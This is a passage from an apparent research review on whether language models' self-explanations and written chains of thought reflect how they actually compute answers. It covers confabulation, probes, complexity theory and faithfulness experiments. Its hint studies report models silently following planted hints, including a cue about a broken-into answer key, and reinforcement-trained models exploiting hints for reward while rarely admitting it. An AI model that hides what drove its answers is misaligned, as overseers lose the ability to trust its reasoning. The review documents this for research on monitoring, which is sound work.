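- The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5.

Together the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. A trace of this longer conversation showed the same two paths.

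Claude's reply correctly explains why 36 plus 59 is 95, but it is false as a report of how Claude found the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add through training that did not require its method to match any description.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. They gave reasons that sounded sensible, much as Claude described a sensible way to add.

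The comparison is imperfect, because a person who describes carrying the 1 has usually used that method many times and can often remember doing so, while Claude might never have used it to produce an answer directly. But confabulation in people shows that someone can give a false account of their own thinking and still be able to explain other things. A shopper who is wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings may still understand why apples fall. Claude's mistake is therefore good evidence against trusting its descriptions of itself, but only weak evidence about whether it can explain the world.

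Claude also used the digit mechanism in a text that never mentioned addition, so the mechanism was more general than a memorised sum. One of its features was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

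Anthropic has since tried a more direct way to put a model's internal states into words. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Developers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can succeed at this without being true. A library shelf mark, for instance, identifies a book without describing its contents. Similarly, a sentence could contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. The method recovers about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but this figure measures how closely two lists of numbers match, not whether the English description is accurate.

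Interventions provide a better check. For the couplet about the rabbit, Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, computed how this changed the rebuilt activation, and applied the same change to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the state affected the rhyme, but not whether more ambitious descriptions are right, such as "the model believes it is being tested." A state that merely registered the artificial wording of a test might respond to the same interventions.

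### Detecting errors from activations

If something inside a model distinguishes errors from correct answers, a probe might be able to detect it. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of true and false material. Probes that read a single middle layer had AUROC scores between 0.904 and 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct item, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

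As with Lee's puzzles, such high scores do not prove that a model represents truth, because the probe may have detected some other difference between the true and false items.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a difference of this kind. They asked two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, more than 12,000 factual questions and sorted the errors by whether they depended on what the model associated with the name in the question. To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model answers. They counted an error as dependent if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers.

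A model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a strong association, since Obama lived there for years and the two names often appear together. In the researchers' example, the same association gives a correct answer when the question is where he studied. A model that invents a birthplace for an unknown person has no such association.

| | Errors without a strong association | Errors from a strong association |
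|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama 3's errors | 84% | 16% |
| Detection from internal signals (AUROC) | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Errors the model learned to refuse after training | 82% | 33% |

The detectors could identify when a model was guessing without relevant knowledge, but often missed cases where it had recalled the wrong thing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. This fits the Karpathy example, where a familiar name helped to switch off the refusal. The problem is therefore worse for popular subjects. Among those with the most Wikipedia readers, strong associations caused about 29% of all errors.

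*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a probe can detect hallucinations using only the activations of a separate observer model that reads the finished answer. When all of one model's answers were left out of the probe's training data, its AUROC on that model's answers fell by only about 0.02. The text itself must therefore contain useful clues, so a successful probe does not show that the model that wrote the answer contained any sign of the error while writing it.

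Probe results are evidence against the claim that errors and correct answers are always alike inside a model. They support the guessing account better than the idea of a general sense of truth. Probes work worst on confident errors, which are the most important ones to catch.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a philosophical account of this mixture. They argue that language models do more than match patterns of words, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways to refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it represents facts about how things are related and can track changing situations, as the Othello network did with the board. At the third, which they call principled understanding, it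 replaces separate facts with a rule that produces them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that other researchers trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

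The researchers then worked out what it had learned. The network represented each number as a rotation:

- 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175.2°
- 71 is 71/113 of a full turn, or about 226.2°
- together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°
- 41.4° is 13/113 of a full turn, so the answer is 13

On one circle, neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. The network therefore used several circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

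This is a clear counterexample to the idea that training on examples can produce only a store of associations. The rule covers sums the network has never seen, and for each one it excludes all 112 wrong answers. It is more debatable whether following the rule amounts to understanding. A mechanical calculator also follows a rule that covers new cases, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network learned its rule by itself and that the rule unifies separate facts. But the network cannot explain why the rule works or apply it to a different problem, so it falls well short of the kind of explanation Chomsky and colleagues have in mind.

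Large models rarely work this neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which general rules, memorised text and crude shortcuts run in parallel and together determine the answer. Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 are a small example. The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a part of a model that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but parts that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one whose conclusion is about apples and fruit.

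### Working back from an error to its cause

If several mechanisms contribute to each answer, a model can have a correct mechanism and still answer wrongly because others outweighed it. It can also answer correctly without one, because several shortcuts can add up to the same result as a rule. Critics and enthusiasts are therefore both mistaken when they use one hallucination or one good answer to judge whether a model reasons.

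When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer, 1, is in the question itself, so missing knowledge does not explain the error. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model receiving the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. A related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, counted correctly by spelling out the word first.

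Repeating a question also helps. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, that suggests it is guessing. If it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace every time, a strong association is a likelier cause. Each pattern rules out some possibilities and suggests where to intervene, though neither reveals the mechanism in detail.

The paper Claude attributed to Karpathy was by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. We would learn more from asking Claude who wrote it than from the false answer. If Claude could list all three, it had the information that ruled out Karpathy and failed to use it. If not, it was guessing from the fact that Karpathy and the paper are both famous in the same field.

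## What written intermediate steps can add to a model's computation

DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly after spelling the word out. When language models write out their working, they often solve problems they otherwise get wrong. The working may be reasoning, it may only give the network more room to compute, or the model may be copying the form of solutions in its training data.

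### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models eight example problems before each new one, with a few sentences of working before each example's answer. Prompts usually gave only the example questions and answers. Adding the working raised the accuracy of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the benchmark of word problems that includes Natalia's clips. Much smaller models gained little or nothing, and often wrote fluent but illogical steps.

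A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. Reasoning models now write out their steps without that instruction.

Wei's team also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots about as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it gave its answer before the working. Neither did better than answering directly, so those models gained only from meaningful text written before the answer.

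### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer processes every token through the same fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, but nothing computed higher up. If a 40-layer model answers without writing intermediate steps, no result can pass through more than 40 layers. But when the model writes a token, a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom, so after ten written tokens a result may have passed through as many as 440 layers (11 × 40).

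Consider a ball hidden under one of three cups. It starts in position 1, and someone swaps the cups four times.

| Cups swapped | Position of the ball afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |

If a model writes down the position after every swap, each step is easy because it needs only the last position and the next swap. If it answers at once, it has to process all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but this takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and more for longer games.

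Three cups allow a better shortcut. Swapping cups a and b moves a ball from position x to position a + b − x, if we count in threes, so that 0 means 3 and 4 means 1. The four swaps above have the sums 3, 5, 3 and 4, so the ball ends up at 4 − 3 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 4, which is position 1. A network can add a list like this in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

No one knows a shortcut like this for five cups. The theory of written steps starts from David Barrington's proof, in the 1980s, that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in a large class called NC¹.

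### What theorists have proved and what they assume

Four classes of problem matter here. Each contains the one before it.

- **TC⁰**: problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A gate may take any number of inputs and may compute "and", "or", "not" or "most of these are true". The number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³.
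- **NC¹**: problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.
- **L**: problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- **P**: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of intermediate steps it may write. The first row of the table comes from earlier work that the paper builds on.

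| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. In the cup game, the state is the position of the ball. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that can do much more than a finite automaton. It simulates a general-purpose computer by writing one token for each step the computer takes and using its earlier tokens to recover what the computer had stored.

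Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a related result for arithmetic in 2023. A transformer of fixed depth that must answer immediately cannot evaluate expressions of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length, but a transformer of constant size can evaluate them by writing out the simplification line by line.

Both results need an assumption to show that steps help. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class, some transformer might track five cups without writing anything. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, and *Applicative theories can count* (November 2026) lists whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ as one. AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, that November,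 but the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes, according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

Some comparisons no longer depend on any assumption. In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer with L layers must be very wide to apply L functions one after another, and they described a task that becomes exponentially easier with a chain of thought. Their bound is less general than the one for five cups, because it no longer applies if the transformer has one more layer.

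Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, compared longer chains with shorter ones. They proved that once the number of steps is at least the input length n, a slightly faster rate of growth always allows a transformer to solve new problems. For example, n^1.01 steps are strictly more powerful than n steps. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Ordinary computers can imitate transformers, and transformers can imitate ordinary computers, at a known cost in time. A classical theorem holds that computers given sufficiently more time can solve more problems. Together these facts show that n⁹ steps are more powerful than n.
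2. Suppose that n^1.01 steps were no more powerful than n. Adding meaningless symbols to the end of every input makes it longer, and so stretches this equality to larger numbers of steps. It follows that n^1.02 steps are no more powerful than n^1.01.
3. Repeating the argument 800 times leads to the conclusion that n⁹ steps are no more powerful than n, which contradicts the first point.

The stretching works only for n or more steps, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a transformer that writes n steps can solve more problems than one that writes none.

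All these theorems concern what some setting of a network's weights could compute on inputs of any length. Training may never find that setting, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention. However, real models process only inputs of limited length, and a deep one could in principle track five cups through a few hundred swaps in a single pass.

Even so, the theorems are relevant to the charge that language models are incapable "by design". If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps does have a limit by design, and writing them removes that limit. The model is still limited by time and memory, as people and ordinary computers are.

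### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The transformers failed on harder lists when they answered immediately, but succeeded when they first wrote a string of dots. A list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples, and the dots gave the transformers more positions at which to check them in parallel.

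The network wrote the same dots whatever it had computed, so they carried no information and could not feed a result back into the bottom layer. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore still the number of layers, and a transformer that writes only dots stays within TC⁰. Dots can help with many small checks that don't depend on one another, but they should not help with a long game of five cups, where each position depends on the one before.

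Dots did not improve the results of the models that Wei's team tested in 2022, and Pfau's networks learned to use them only with carefully designed training. Later models seem to benefit from filler more easily. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in December 2025 that some recent models, answering without written reasoning, solved more mathematics problems when the prompt contained filler text or repeated the problem.

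### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the intermediate steps in a model's training data need to be correct. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example gave the maze, then a log of the squares a standard search algorithm had examined, then the path. The algorithm has exact rules, so a program could check every line of the logs the trained models wrote.

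Models trained on logs as well as paths found more correct paths than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid log before a correct path. The researchers also trained models on mazes paired with logs from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the right logs, and they did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

So a chain can improve a model's answers even when its content is unrelated to the problem, but it is less clear why. The irrelevant logs may have worked like Pfau's dots, or learning to write them may have improved the network in some other way. The result covers only small models on one family of tasks, and mazes of limited size may not need a long series of dependent steps. Someone tracking five cups does need those steps, and an irrelevant list of positions would not help them.

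### Steps outside the training distribution

Another group at the same university, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, asked in 2025 whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "a mirage". They trained small networks from scratch to transform short strings of letters while writing out each step. One rule moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moved the letters around within the string. The networks were almost perfect on combinations of rules they had been trained on. On new combinations their accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and changes in the length or format of the problem also lowered it. A little training on the new cases quickly restored their accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that the networks had matched patterns in their data rather than learned to reason.

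Sometimes a network wrote the wrong steps and still got the right answer. This can happen because the two rules give the same result in either order. For example, applying the alphabet rule to ABCD gives NOPQ, and moving the first letter to the end then gives OPQN. Starting with the move gives BCDA, which the alphabet rule also turns into OPQN.

Critics objected to drawing conclusions about chatbots from these networks. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argued that the networks were far too small, and that mechanical letter puzzles don't require weighing up one approach and switching to another, as reasoning models do. He also pointed out that people reason less well on unfamiliar problems, and the study didn't compare the networks with people.

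The objections seem right about chatbots, but the experiment still usefully complements the theorems. Even a modest network could apply the two letter rules in any order if its weights were set correctly, but training on a narrow set of examples didn't produce those weights. So a model that could in principle follow a procedure may not have learned it, and tests on familiar problems can't show whether it has.

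### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model might do without the words if they matter less than the computation. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input instead of picking a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), whereas a vector contains thousands of numbers and could represent several possible next steps at once.

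Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites evidence that such vectors can outperform written chains on problems that require backtracking. He also cites studies in which researchers could tell from the hidden states whether an answer would be right before the model had written the relevant steps. He concludes that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the hidden states and treat the text as a partial view of it. But he concedes that few studies change the meaning of the text while holding the amount of computation fixed. Without that control, a gain from meaningful steps may come only from the extra computation.

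Hidden vectors may also turn out to be idle. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after a series of hidden vectors. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words. Kshirsagar then interfered with the vectors:

| Change to the hidden vectors | Effect on legal moves |
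|---|---|
| One fixed vector in every position | None detected |
| Random noise of similar size | None detected |
| Vectors removed | Slightly fewer |
| Every number set to zero | Collapse, to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after |

The collapse is probably weak evidence about the vectors' content, because a string of zeros is unlike anything the network normally receives. A fixed vector with no information about the board worked as well as the real ones. Kshirsagar concludes that the practice had improved the network's weights and that the model wasn't using its "thoughts" when it played. The experiment covers one model and one game, and a network may be able to tell whether a chess move is legal without intermediate steps. It doesn't show that hidden vectors would contribute nothing on a problem that needs them.

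### When the steps are the reasoning they read as

In the three-cup game, a model could write a correct list of the ball's positions but get its answer from the alternating sum. The list would then be a false account of how the model found the answer, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 was a false account of how it added. In a long enough game with five cups, there is no known way for the model to find the answer without passing intermediate results forward through its text, and the ball's position is the natural result to pass.

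Even then, the model may not use the text in the way a reader would understand it, since a network could use "cup 2" as a private code for something else. A chain of written steps shows the model's actual reasoning when each line states a result that the model needs and uses to work out the next line. This is most likely on problems too long to solve in a single pass. Developers can also enforce it. Wang describes systems in which a separate solver calculates the answer from the written steps, regardless of what the model computed internally.

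A model whose chain fails this test can still work out what would have happened otherwise. Without the second swap in the three-cup game, the ball would have gone to position 2, back to 1 and then to 3. A model that relies on its list can find this by redoing the list from the changed line, and a model that relies on the sum can find it by leaving out the 5, since 4 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 3. Both can also write that the ball could not be under cup 1. The two models might write identical text, and only altering a line and checking whether the answer changes would distinguish them.

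## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Since 2023, researchers have been altering lines in chains of thought to see whether the answers change. The results are easy to misread because people often treat four different questions about a chain as one.

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Is a step load-bearing? | Remove or change it and see whether the answer changes |
| Is the chain faithful? | Find out what produced the answer and compare that with what the chain reports |
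| Is it logically valid? | Check whether each line follows from the question and the earlier lines |
| Does it read well? | Ask a reader |

A written step can be wrong and still produce the answer, as when a model miscopies a number and carries the mistake through. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was valid and read well, but it didn't describe how Claude computed the answer. A correct answer doesn't show that the written steps produced it either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that each line logically needs with the earlier steps that the model's predictions depended on. The mismatch between them was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

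### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences, and altered them in three ways. They cut a chain short and asked for the answer at once, put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest, or reworded the opening and let the model continue.

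In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. Its answer depended on this step. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

The last two columns of the table give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the chain.

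| Questions | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its chain of thought most for algebra, which it did badly without one, and hardly at all for school science, which it could already do. On the logic questions, the chain changed many answers but barely improved the score, so written steps can affect answers without making them more accurate. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that its phrasing carried hidden information.

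On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this finding came from a single family of models. Its title also suggests a simpler reading, that a model needs the chain less if it can already answer the question.

These tests measure reliance, which is only part of faithfulness. If a model notices a planted mistake and corrects it, its answer stays the same, which counts as ignoring the chain. A chain that comes too late to affect the answer could still correctly describe how the model reached it.

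### Planted hints

An answer can also depend on something the written steps leave out. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting a wrong answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers significantly, but the written steps did not mention them. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a subtler cue, in which a black square marks the correct option in each worked example and then a wrong option in the real question.

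Later hint experiments follow much the same procedure:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged a hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

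Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. It also depended on the hint:

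| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement. The choice of judge certainly affects the score. On the same chains, Young's main judge gave Qwen3.5-27B 68.3%, while a procedure that began with a keyword search gave it 98.9%, so no single percentage can represent how faithful a model is.

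A model may also acknowledge helpful and harmful hints at different rates. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains in Young's experiment mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of a chain anyway.

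### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete chains as unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer. Their own hint experiment on three small models classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced those chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The models had therefore been using some of the chains that failed the hint test.

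They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 would mention it. They see this as evidence that the single chains were merely incomplete. But if each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time. A user normally sees one chain, which would still usually leave the professor out. For the black squares and the data tags, extra samples made little difference.

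Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Roughly, this means taking a chain written under the influence of a hint, removing the hint from the question, and checking whether the chain alone still leads to the hinted answer. They found that part of the effect passed through chains that never mentioned the hint. The model had written an argument for the professor's answer, and that argument helped produce the answer.

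The model's answer depends on such a chain, but the chain still misleads anyone who wants to know why the model gave that answer. An explanation would have to mention the professor's remark, because the model would have chosen another option without it, and a reader could not tell this from the chain.

### Following one answer sentence by sentence

To find out which steps matter, researchers can track the probability of the final answer after each written step. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A model writes six sentences and answers that the ball costs 5 cents. After each sentence, researchers can force the model to answer immediately. They can also let it continue from that point 50 times and count how often it ends at 5 cents. The numbers below are invented.

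| The chain so far ends with... | Probability of "5 cents" if forced to answer | Free continuations that end at "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing written yet) | 10% | 40 of 50 |
| 1. The two cost $1.10 and differ by $1. | 10% | 40 of 50 |
| 2. Perhaps the ball costs 10 cents. | 4% | 35 of 50 |
| 3. Then the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. | 30% | 48 of 50 |
| 4. If the ball costs x, then 2x + 1 = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10. | 97% | 50 of 50 |
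| 5. The ball costs 5 cents. | 99% | 50 of 50 |
| 6. Check: 0.05 + 1.05 = 1.10. | 99% | 50 of 50 |

With forced answers, the equation in sentence 4 matters most, because it raises the probability by 67 points. With free continuations, sentence 3 matters most, because it rules out 10 cents and raises the share of successful continuations from 70% to 96%. The equation then adds only four points, because once the text has ruled out 10 cents, the model almost always goes on to write a similar equation anyway. Sentence 6 is valid and reassuring, but it changes neither the probability nor the share of successful continuations.

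The row for the empty chain also shows a difference between being likely to reach an answer and already having it. Before any steps are written, the model is 80% likely to reach an answer that it would give only 10% of the time if it had to answer at once.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to study gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They kept only chains that raised the probability of the final answer by at least 0.5, which guaranteed a rise in every chain, but they found that the rise usually occurred in one sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. They call the steps after it epiphenomenal,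 meaning that these steps accompany the answer without affecting it.

Gemma 4's answer often stopped changing after only 13% to 23% of its chain of thought, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after that point as before it. A model can therefore keep writing as if it had doubts after its answer has stopped changing.

To check the boundary, the team altered some of the numbers in chains from gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

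| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. When they altered the early part, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to correct the error, but they left the early part intact when they altered the later part. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text.

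Calling the later steps epiphenomenal also depends partly on hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest jump would probably have come at that check, and the boundary would have been placed there. Proofreading a page without errors leaves it unchanged, but would have mattered if the page had contained an error. Researchers could test whether the later steps work the same way by planting an error before the boundary, letting the model finish, and measuring how often it recovers.

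At some point before the boundary in many chains, gpt-oss-20b would have given a different answer with high confidence, which it later abandoned. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Abandoning an answer is a kind of elimination, and it had an effect, but the experiment does not show whether the model dropped an answer because it had found a reason against it.

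The team also trained probes to recognise the boundary from a model's activations, so that the model could stop writing there. In the best cases this cut the typical chain by 55%. One of those cases was Gemma 4 on the problems used to train the probe, where the probe fired too early in 16% of chains and never fired in 25%. Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On the same problems, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its accuracy when it skipped 39% of its text, and 98% when the probe fired later and it skipped 26%. On the logic puzzles, its accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though it skipped only 6% of its text.

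### Whether readers can spot the steps that matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead sampled 50 free continuations from each step, mainly with small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one chain for a geometry problem, two sentences that look much alike had different effects. The first was about whether the model had misread the set-up, and the chance did not change. The later one was about whether it had put point A in the wrong place. The model had made a sign error, and finding it raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

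Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test were consequential. A step can be logically necessary without being consequential in this sense. For example, the answer to a long true-or-false expression may depend on a step that works out one part of it, but a strong model would get that part right in nearly every continuation, so writing the step doesn't improve the model's chances.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to judge each step's importance from the text. The best of four judges scored one-ninth of what a perfect judge could have, given the random error in the measurements. Further training helped, mostly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% in correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because their decisive step is often the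 one that states the answer.

This is good evidence that the text is a poor guide to which steps changed the outcome. The text may still be informative about the problem, since a reader can check whether the sign error was real without knowing how much the correction helped the model.

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. Du and colleagues' method lets the model write out a full solution each time, so, as with the bat and ball, a high chance of success at the start may mean only that the model reliably works out the answer as it writes. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

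The same caution applies to their test with a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which someone had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt suggested that the person had done nothing wrong. The hint had largely determined the model's conclusion, but the model might still have needed to write out an argument to reach it, as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results suggest.

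### Changing a step inside the network

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing a written step, which changes the text the model reads, with changing the model's activations while leaving the text alone. Their questions require the model to look up a series of facts about things with invented names. For example, a prompt might state that Blick's teacher is Dorp, that Dorp's neighbour is Fenn and that Tarn's neighbour is Sool, then ask for the neighbour of Blick's teacher. The model writes "Dorp" as its first step and answers "Fenn".

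If someone changes the written "Dorp" to "Tarn", a model that uses the step should answer "Sool". This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes, because an edit that only disrupted the model would rarely produce that name. To run the test on the model's internal activations, the researchers took the activations from a run in which the model had written "Tarn" and inserted them at the word "Dorp".

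| Change | Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |
| Insert activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| Insert activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
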